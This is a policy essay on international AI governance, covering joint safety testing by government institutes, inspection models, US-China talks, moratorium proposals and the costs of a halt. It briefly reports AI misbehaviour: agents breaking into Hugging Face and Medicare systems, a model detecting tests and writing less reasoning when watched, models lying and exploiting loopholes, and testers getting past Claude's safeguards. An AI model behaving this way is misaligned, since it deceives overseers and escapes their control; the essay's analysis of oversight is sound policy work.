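The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It also noted that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The report recommends no policies, and the UN panel's yearly summary must likewise be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The UN resolution called for the panel's work to inform a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026.

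Critics of such reviews say that consensus is slow to reach and produces weak conclusions. A text that every government must accept tends to include only what the most reluctant government will tolerate. The IPCC completed its fifth assessment in 2014 and its sixth in 2023. If three generations of frontier models appear in a year, as Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords, a nine-year cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI.

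The *International AI Safety Report* avoids much of this delay because no government has to approve its wording. Its team published two short updates between the first and second editions. But the lack of approval also gives the report less authority. Governments can ignore it, whereas they can't easily dispute an IPCC summary they have approved. The United States reportedly declined to back the 2026 edition after supporting the first. The United States and Paraguay were also the only countries to vote against appointing the UN panel's members, while 117 voted in favour.

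Speed matters more than unanimous approval when reviewing AI research, at least while the science changes this fast. A larger weakness than the lack of unanimity is that reviewers of published work can't see what companies keep private, including how they test models that only their own staff use.

### Frazier's case for research before regulation

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier argues that governments should prioritize international research on AI's risks over regulation. He proposes a cycle in which researchers identify risks and make recommendations, lawmakers act on them, and researchers then study the remaining questions. He complains that American politicians have skipped the first step. A Senate working group's 2024 plan recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation but was far less specific about studying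 the risks.

His example is car safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that grew out of insurers' wish to pay fewer claims, designs crash tests from accident reports and publishes the results. Regulators use the findings to update their standards, and the next cars undergo harder tests. Fewer than ten engineers and scientists do the institute's core work. Before such tests existed, lawmakers had to rely on accident reports that often left out the cause.

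Frazier wants the AI version to be international because data, computing power and expertise are scarce, and countries can gather more of them together. Secure funding from many members could also make the researchers more independent. He considers two models, CERN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, brings scientists from many countries together to use shared machines. He thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work, because CERN arose in unusual historical conditions and particle physics is an unusual kind of research. He prefers an IPCC for AI, which needs fewer resources and suits a field whose researchers work in many places.

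His preference for an IPCC for AI doesn't fit his reasons well. A shortage of computing power is a reason to buy it jointly, as CERN's members do with particle accelerators. But the IPCC runs no experiments, so an IPCC for AI would not relieve the shortage. The problem with a CERN for AI that trained its own frontier models is that it would be doing capabilities research. A more promising joint project would be a shared computing centre where researchers from many countries test existing open-weight models. This would cost much less than building frontier models and would not require any company's permission.

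The car example doesn't show that research must come first either, because crash researchers need accident reports, and American regulators require manufacturers to report certain crashes. AI researchers will have little to study unless someone makes developers report incidents and give testers access. Frazier's worry that early rules will become outdated is a good argument against detailed technical requirements, but a much weaker one against a duty to disclose, which a legislature could impose now and which would provide data for the research he wants.

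### How a joint test works

Testers can learn things that no company has published. In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes jointly examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. Anthropic let both institutes use the model but kept control of its weights. Each institute ran its own tests of the model's safeguards and of its abilities in biology, hacking and software development.

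The hacking results seemed to conflict. The American institute used 40 publicly available challenges, of which the new model solved 32.5% and the best earlier model solved 35%. The British institute used a different set, which included challenges it had written itself. Of the apprentice-level cybersecurity challenges in that set, the new model solved 36% and the best earlier model solved 29%.

The institutes published their results side by side and compared each with earlier models' results on the same challenges. An average would have meant little because the challenges differed in difficulty. In the American test, the new model solved 13 challenges, one fewer than the earlier model. Both institutes' results are consistent with the new model being roughly as good at hacking as the best models before it. Both institutes also got past the model's safeguards.

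The British institute kept its own challenges private because published ones can end up in training data, and a later model may then score well by reproducing memorized answers. But outsiders had to trust that part of the result, which is easier when a second government has worked on the same model.

A day after the two institutes published, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In the network's first exercise, institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, multilingual ability, and whether it invented facts that were not in a document it had to use. They found that small differences in method could change the scores.

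Singapore led the second exercise, in which institutes put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards were more reliable in some languages than in others. The institutes had another AI model grade the answers and people check them, and the people sometimes disagreed with the model. The participants concluded that they needed translations that fit each culture and clearer instructions for human graders. A third exercise, in 2025, covered the risk of AI agents leaking private information, committing fraud or hacking. Its main aim was to learn how to run such tests, so it provides little evidence of how dangerous the agents were.

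None of these exercises uncovered a major new danger. They are more useful for checking whether different testers get the same answer, as medical laboratories do when they analyse the same blood sample. If British and Japanese tests of one model gave different results for no good reason, a company could quote whichever was more flattering. The group has no Chinese member. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work fairly.

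### Dangerous findings and trade secrets

Sharing some safety findings would help the people the research is meant to stop. A report that a model can assist with a biological weapon might list the steps where the model helped most, and a report on weak safeguards might explain how to remove them. Some foreign governments are unfriendly, and information is more likely to leak when ten institutes have it than when only one does.

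A government can usually protect its people without knowing the dangerous method itself, as long as it knows which model is dangerous, how much more help the model gives than a textbook or search engine, and which defences work. Institutes can share those conclusions widely and restrict the prompts and methods to a few people with security clearance. Software researchers similarly tell the maker about a flaw first and usually publish about 90 days later, when the maker has had time to fix it. Delayed publication works for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, but nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so testers may have to keep a dangerous method for such a model secret indefinitely.

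Secrecy can also hide embarrassing details. If the developer alone decides what to remove from a report, readers can't tell whether the removed details were dangerous or just embarrassing. A second institute that has seen the full version can confirm that the cuts were necessary without revealing what was cut.

Trade secrets are easier to protect than companies sometimes imply. Testers can measure what a model can do by using it, preferably with its safety filters switched off, and they seldom need the training data or the code. Interpretability research is more intrusive because it requires access to the weights, and anyone who stole those would have the whole model. A company could let foreign researchers do that work on its own machines and check that they take away only results.

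### Inspecting developers

Both institutes needed Anthropic's consent to test Claude. Inspectors have a legal right to enter a site or demand information, but nobody yet has such a right over AI developers worldwide. The European Commission, which acts for the European Union's 27 member countries, comes closest. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and request access to the source code. Since August 2026, it can also fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives officials outside the United States real power over American developers, though the law may not cover a model that a company uses only on its own premises.

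People who want stronger scrutiny often point to nuclear inspection. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure and sample nuclear material, monitor it with seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the country's own accounts. They check whether enough has gone missing to make a bomb, an amount the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

An AI model has no physical material for inspectors to weigh. Its ability to hack depends partly on the tools and instructions people give it, so that ability can improve without any change to the weights. Someone can also copy the weights to another site over a network. Inspectors would therefore have to examine a developer's conduct as well as its models. They could read incident records, check who can copy the weights, and compare the test results that managers saw with those the company published. Checking compliance with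 a halt would be a different and harder task.

The nuclear agency also learned that inspectors can miss a great deal when the host country decides what they see. Before the Gulf War of 1991, its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme. The agency responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Similarly, if AI inspectors could examine only released models, they would miss the models that companies use internally, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

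Sceptics say that powerful states will never submit to inspection, and nuclear history partly supports them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, while its five recognised nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. That arrangement still does some good, because its purpose is to stop new countries from getting the bomb. But the same arrangement for AI would exempt the two countries where most of the danger arises. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI.

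The objection is decisive against a world inspectorate for now, but weaker against rules for market access, because a company can accept those even if its government dislikes them. Countries whose markets are too small to influence OpenAI individually could adopt the European rules together, or buy AI for public services only from companies that let outside experts examine their safety records. Companies may also admit resident evaluators voluntarily, but they could later remove them.

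### Where the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments can talk to each other without admitting inspectors. In 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little cooperation followed. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Xi and Trump agreed to an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said at the time that the two countries wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

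Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first session in the United States in September. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing went on calling it artificial intelligence, though its foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

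The September agreement on a US-China communication channel for AI incidents left most practical details open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House announcement gave no date for the channel to open and did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report one.

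The Medicare intrusion shows why speed would be the hardest of these to achieve. Suppose an American company's agent, during a test, enters the computers of a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials would want to know within hours whether it was a deliberate attack. American officials might not know, because the company might not have recorded the incident yet. OpenAI took nearly two months to record what its agent had done in Australia. A hotline between governments will help little in such a case unless each government also requires its companies to detect these incidents and report them at once.

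The channel and the dialogue were on the agenda again when Trump visited Shenzhen for a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. Bessent had said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In its account of the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

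The presidents' meeting was separate from the exchange due by November. The two governments set the exchange for 27 November after several rounds of preparation on the agenda and the participants, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, three days before the scheduled date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed that the countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

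This would be a sensible next topic, because the two governments could compare their tests without revealing their best models. They could each test the same open-weight model, as the institutes' network did with Llama, and see whether they reached the same conclusions. But before the summit, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calling a treaty on the scale of nuclear arms control "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

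### Countries without frontier models

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out nearly four-fifths of the world's people. Smaller countries have begun to make their own arrangements. In November 2026 China and Australia agreed to hold a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. The UN panel and the network of institutes also include members from poorer countries, but governments that have no one to send gain little from membership.

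Including these countries can improve the science. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Kiswahili, a criminal anywhere can use translation software to get the answer. Kenya's part in the network's language tests therefore helped to protect people in other countries too.

Poorer countries also have their own interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half in some countries. Blomquist and colleagues warn against safety requirements that unduly limit the use of AI to reduce poverty, and add that some safety measures may themselves need advanced AI. If a country has no part in setting the tests, they could cover dangers to rich countries but omit its own.

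Money would solve part of this problem. Twenty posts for experts from countries without an institute would cost $10 million a year, at the $500,000 per safety researcher assumed earlier. A richer country could fund the posts from its own research programme and place the experts in an existing institute, where they would learn to run the tests and could take the methods home.

A right to take part in investigations of AI incidents would also help. When an airliner crashes, international rules normally put the country where it happened in charge of the investigation and entitle the country that built the aircraft to take part. These investigations aim to prevent further accidents rather than assign blame. Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare intrusion, and American officials and OpenAI's engineers would have supplied the records. Other governments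 could have used the findings to check their own systems.

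## What a moratorium would stop, and the case for one

Money for safety research and visits by foreign inspectors would both leave AI development running. A moratorium would stop some of it, but its supporters disagree about which part to stop and for how long. Four questions bring out the differences between their proposals:

1. What would it stop?
2. Whom would it bind?
3. What would set it off?
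4. What would end it?

### The main proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised the open letter of March 2023. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The following month, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out what such a prohibition could look like as a treaty.

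Three more proposals followed in autumn 2026. In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in other advanced development. On 29 September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a worldwide moratorium (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) sets out their demands. The third proposal, from the AI researcher David Krueger, targets chips. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), he argues for a "hardwired pause", which he and other researchers had set out in October.

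| Proposal | What it would stop | Whom it would bind | What would set it off | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, voluntarily at first | Nothing further: it should start at once | The passing of at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Nothing further | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
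| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | Agreement between those two | Strong evidence of safety, perhaps after decades |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence for good, other advanced development for now | People and companies under US law | A vote in Congress | For the pause, a working regulator with clear rules |
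| Civil society call, September 2026 | Development, sale and financing of frontier models | Governments, companies and investors everywhere | Nothing further | Five conditions, mostly new laws |
| Hardwired pause, October 2026 | Production of chips that can train frontier models | The United States and China, with help from countries that supply chip factories | An agreement that each side can check | The passing of about ten years |

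### Training runs, research and chips

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted a narrow moratorium. Existing products would have stayed on sale, and most AI researchers could have carried on as before.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop far more. They define superintelligence as AI with cognitive abilities so far above ours that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the treaty would limit the computing used to train AI, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on a computer.

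- Above 10²⁴ operations, countries would ban all training runs.
- For further training of a model that already exists, the ban would start at 10²³.
- Between 10²² and those limits, developers would need approval and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²², anyone could train a model without asking.

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the compute allowed by the upper limit, and training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about five times. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another with that much compute.

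Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is little use for training a large new model. They would reach 10²³, the limit on retraining existing models, in about five months, so that limit looks much easier to break.

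The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea". They think it necessary because better methods can make up for having fewer chips. By the estimate they use, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 27 units of computing today would need one unit in three years, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. The ban would cover work on more capable general models and work that could defeat the inspectors, but would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

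The low compute limit is hard to reconcile with the research ban. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 20 times the limit, and GPT-4 has been in use since 2023. If the research ban worked, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would be much stricter than experience so far requires. If the ban failed, better methods would make the limit too loose within a few years. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and because they expected methods to improve before any treaty took effect. Those are reasons for some margin of safety, but they don't determine how large it should be.

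A hardwired pause would change the hardware rather than the arithmetic of training. Factories would switch to "inference-only" chips, which can run frontier models but cannot practically train them. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the same research group, explains that the older chips would then be retired, except for some in scientific centres under international control. Some inference-only chips could have the weights of one approved model built into them. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that the design would stop AI models as well as people from training successor models, so it would end recursive self-improvement by that route.

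Krueger had earlier proposed getting rid of AI chips and the factories that build them, in the therealartificialintelligence post *systematically dismantle the ai compute*. The newer plan is more attractive because a country could keep the AI it has. Both plans depend on the fact that only a few companies can make the chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy the supply chain, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* from If Anyone Builds It.

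The campaigners' call could go further than any of these, depending on how one reads it. They define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm, and they tell companies to stop deploying and selling it immediately. Taken literally, this would withdraw products that millions of people use. Their demand to governments covers development, financing and sale, but not deployment. A legislator who likes the proposal should find out which version its supporters want.

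The Sanders–Casar bill has a similar problem. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition under which the AI must exceed human performance in most domains. Under the summary's broader definition, the bill would also ban AGI, which the leading companies are openly trying to build. The difference matters because violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

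A halt to training would also not affect models that companies have already trained. A ban on new training would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were already running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists limits on both training and running models among the powers that authorities may need. Scher and colleagues agree that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will have to control its use, and that this would be more invasive.

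### Who would have to stop, and until when

The 2023 letter was addressed to companies, and governments were to step in only if the companies did not act quickly. The later proposals put governments in charge. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Their proposed treaty therefore begins with an executive council of two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Other countries would join later, and those that stayed outside would lose access to AI chips. Indians and Brazilians might therefore have to obey limits on which their governments had no vote. The two powers may accept no other arrangement, but this one is hard to reconcile with the complaint that a few decision-makers now choose the risks for everyone.

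Most supporters want a halt to start immediately. An alternative is to prepare for one and wait for a warning, such as clear signs of recursive self-improvement. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took roughly this position, and Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* stresses that they did not call for a pause. Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and because chips will spread and governments may build secret facilities in the meantime. Unpredictability alone is not enough to justify halting now, since the same argument would have supported a halt ten years ago. Evidence that the danger is now close is also needed. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence, though they are a long way from superintelligence.

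Each group's conditions for ending a halt show what it fears most. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions including years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The campaigners ask for independent certification, disclosure of safety spending and incidents, legal duties to prevent harm to people and the environment, a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, and strict limits in critical sectors such as health and finance. Governments could meet most of the campaigners' conditions by passing laws, perhaps within a few years, while alignment remained unsolved. Preventing a catastrophe would then depend on the ban on uncontrollable capabilities.

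A moratorium for a fixed period is easier to check, but the research may not finish on schedule. Krueger wants an "indefinite" moratorium, although he and his colleagues designed the hardwired pause to last around a decade, or longer if training methods improve slowly. A moratorium that ends when developers meet certain conditions makes more sense, provided someone trustworthy can decide when they have met them. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place after the other had concluded that the danger was over.

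### What the signatories of 2023 expected

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the open letter why they had signed. The two students wrote the paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it was not peer reviewed. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory at MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 of them in interviews.

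Almost none of the signatories interviewed had signed the letter with much hope of a six-month pause, and none was confident that one was realistic. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted regulators or the public to pay attention. Most were more worried about problems such as misinformation, fraud and lost jobs than about extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, was an exception, and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough to stop.

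Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample was very small and biased. They contacted signatories, so they heard almost nothing from experts who had refused to sign, and about three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute. The bias makes one finding more striking, because if even signatories did not expect a pause, opponents are unlikely to have expected one either. No leading laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, launched his own AI company that July.

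All the contributors thought AI development was going too fast. A signature is therefore decent evidence that someone is worried about speed, but weak evidence that they want the measure they signed for. The same is true for the tens of thousands of people who signed the 2025 statement.

### How much support a halt has among voters

Krueger writes that Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause, and that most, including 70% of Democrats, would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. He does not quote the survey questions, and the answers depend heavily on the wording when the idea is this vague. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but someone can believe that and still prefer stricter testing to a halt.

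The pollster YouGov asked over 20,000 American adults a more precise question in April 2023. It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter, then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". About 69% were in favour. A few weeks later, the research group Rethink Priorities asked about a pause in different words and found 51% in favour and 25% against. YouGov's mention of the technology leaders may explain part of the difference.

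A poll for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025 found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is "proven safe and controllable". The institute was also campaigning for a ban, though that does not make the answers wrong. Future polls will be harder to interpret because President Trump now calls all AI "super intelligence", so respondents who oppose a ban on superintelligence may think the pollster means ChatGPT.

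According to Krueger, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in November 2026. These votes are harder to dismiss than polls, and Krueger thinks voters were objecting to AI itself. Some surely were, but the measures concerned buildings that use a lot of electricity, often near voters' homes, so the results don't show how many people would support a treaty that restricted research for decades.

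The Sanders–Casar bill will be a better test of political support. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that employees of several leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Since the election, at least one Democratic member, Yassamin Ansari, has called for her party to put a pause at the top of its agenda in the new Congress.

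### The moral case

The case for a halt depends on four claims:

1. Nobody can undo extinction.
2. Nobody can yet show that superintelligence would stay under human control.
3. The people at risk have not agreed to it.
4. A halt would buy time, and people would use it to reduce the danger.

People usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, as when engineers redesign a bridge after one like it collapses. But nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, feared a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right".

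Extinction would be irreversible, but a convincing explanation of why even a very capable AI could not kill everyone would show that it is the wrong thing to fear. The explanation could be that such an AI would depend on people for electricity and repairs, but it would also have to account for robots that might take over that work. A long run of increasingly serious failures that people noticed and repaired in time would also help, because it would suggest that there would be more than one chance. The incidents of 2026 are a poor start to such a run, since OpenAI was so slow to record the Medicare intrusion.

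The evidence for the claim about control is stronger. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still cannot reliably stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. In tests described by Rodriguez, OpenAI's most capable released model, Astra, could detect about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Superintelligence would presumably be even harder to examine.

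Supporters of a halt ought to change their minds if researchers could predict how a more capable model would behave before training it, and if independent testers confirmed these predictions over several generations of models. It would also help if researchers could find hidden behaviour that someone else had planted in a model, though a method that works on today's models may fail on a more capable one.

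Societies demand evidence in advance that especially dangerous machines are safe. American nuclear regulators aim for less than a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of serious damage to a reactor's core, whereas the median AI researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. The comparison is rough, since engineers calculate the reactor figure from the failure rates of actual parts and the AI figure is a guess. Still, nobody would license a reactor if its designers guessed that the risk of disaster was that high. Opponents can fairly say that nobody could have proved the first aircraft safe either, but an early aircraft could kill only the people in it or under it.

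The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* reports that Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, complained that the world relies almost entirely on a few powerful companies to make the right choices "for all of humanity". The objection that people have not consented to the risk would fail if well-informed people in many countries accepted it in return for the benefits, for example in elections where AI was a main issue. The public support that the 2025 statement requires would also be evidence of consent. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", but he said so long after Americans elected him, and people in other countries had no vote in his election. A halt would also lack full consent, because some people who might have benefited from new AI would not have agreed to wait.

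The value of the extra time is the least certain part of the argument. Scher and colleagues want governments to use it for alignment research and for problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Yudkowsky and Soares would invest in making adult humans more intelligent, a goal few legislatures are likely to be considering. A halt would achieve much less if safety research turned out to need newer models, or if governments did nothing once the pressure to act eased. The record is not encouraging, since Congress had done little to restrain the industry more than three years after the open letter.

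A halt would have some value even if it only postponed the danger. If superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everyone, a ten-year delay would give each person up to half a year of extra life on average (5% of ten years). That is a modest gain for ten years without new AI. If research during the halt also cut the danger from 5% to 4%, it would prevent about 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. A government that stopped AI development without funding safety research would therefore give up most of the benefit.

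If all four claims hold, they support waiting before anyone builds superintelligence. They do not by themselves justify stopping at 10²⁴ operations, or stopping at all today. To justify either, a supporter also has to argue that developers might build superintelligence without noticing. That argument is reasonable, given how poorly tests predict a model's behaviour, but it weakens the further the proposed limit falls below today's models.

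### Why supporters think funding and scrutiny are not enough

A larger research budget cannot guarantee a result by a particular date. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years and alignment might take decades, even a very good research programme would probably finish too late. Many researchers hope to close this gap by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this will work, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and systems capable enough to solve it may already be dangerous. Nobody has shown that they are wrong, but alignment funding was so small until recently that the slow progress to date is weak evidence about what a serious programme could do.

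Scrutiny can reveal a danger without preventing it. Rodriguez says testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Giving regulators the power to block releases would address much of the complaint about Astra, but it would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally, unless regulators also had to approve internal use.

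Many worried researchers are asking for something milder than a halt. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports on an open letter from scientists in 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. The signatories want developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, and an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to humanity's existence. He may well be right about the incidents, since better containment would have prevented at least the attack on Hugging Face. But containment has to keep working as models become better at escaping, and engineers failed to contain models far less capable than superintelligence.

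Another alternative to a halt is a single international project that would build advanced AI carefully while everyone else stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this idea in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from If Anyone Builds It. Their first objection is that nobody knows how to build advanced AI safely, and cooperating wouldn't change that, just as alchemists who cooperate still can't turn lead into gold.

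Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the project's managers to press ahead after failed tests. The operators at Chernobyl carried on with the safety test that destroyed their reactor partly because earlier attempts had failed. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after postponing it three times in quick succession, and all seven people aboard died. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people can bear only about three delays, whereas the head of an AI project would have to refuse thousands of proposals over decades while enthusiastic scientists promised a cure for cancer.

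Such pressure is real, but both examples were chosen because they ended in disaster. NASA had postponed the shuttle flight just before Challenger's last more than three times, once with seconds left in the countdown, and the crew came home safely. Regulators outside the organisation can resist pressure for much longer. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused for more than a year to approve thalidomide, despite constant pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. An AI project would be less likely to repeat NASA's mistake if its safety reviewers worked for another organisation and had nothing to lose by refusing approval.

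The prediction about impatient managers also applies to a moratorium. Somebody would have to keep refusing to lift it, perhaps for decades, while companies promised the same cures. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the conditions that might end their halt, so they would only postpone the problem of running one safely. While a halt lasts, it does have the advantage that its limits stay in place if the officials in charge can't agree on what to do next. A joint project would already have the chips, the staff and a half-finished model, so development could go ahead once a tired committee stopped objecting.

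## Whether a halt would do more harm than good

A halt might be a mistake even if every country obeyed it and no rival could use it to get ahead. People would wait longer for whatever cures and wealth better AI could bring. Safety researchers might learn less without new models. Chips and training methods could accumulate during the halt and make the next advance more sudden. Governments would also have to forbid some scientists from working on some questions.

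### What a year's delay costs

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths. A halt that delayed this by one year would then lead to about 6.2 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people, so the halt would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by 6.2 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.08 percentage points.

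Both the share of deaths prevented and the length of the halt change the answer in proportion:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Fall in extinction risk needed, one-year halt | Ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.008 points | 0.08 points |
| 10% | 0.08 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 0.4 points | 4 points |
| 100% | 0.8 points | 8 points |

The relevant share is the one AI would reach once its medicines were in wide use, even if that took decades. A one-year halt delays every step by a year, so people eventually lose a full year of the benefit at that level.

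Whether a halt could achieve this depends on how large the risk is. If the risk is 5%, the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, a one-year halt has to remove about 1.5% of that risk, which seems achievable if people use the year for safety research. If the risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, the halt has to remove a fifth of it, which would be hard to do in one year.

Counting years of life instead of deaths changes the result, because most people who die in a given year are old. If ordinary medical advances gave each person they saved ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even point would fall from 0.08 to about 0.02 percentage points. With a cure for ageing, someone who died just before it arrived would lose centuries, but so would everyone killed in an extinction, so the extra years would cancel out. But such a cure would prevent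 most deaths, so the bottom row of the table would apply.

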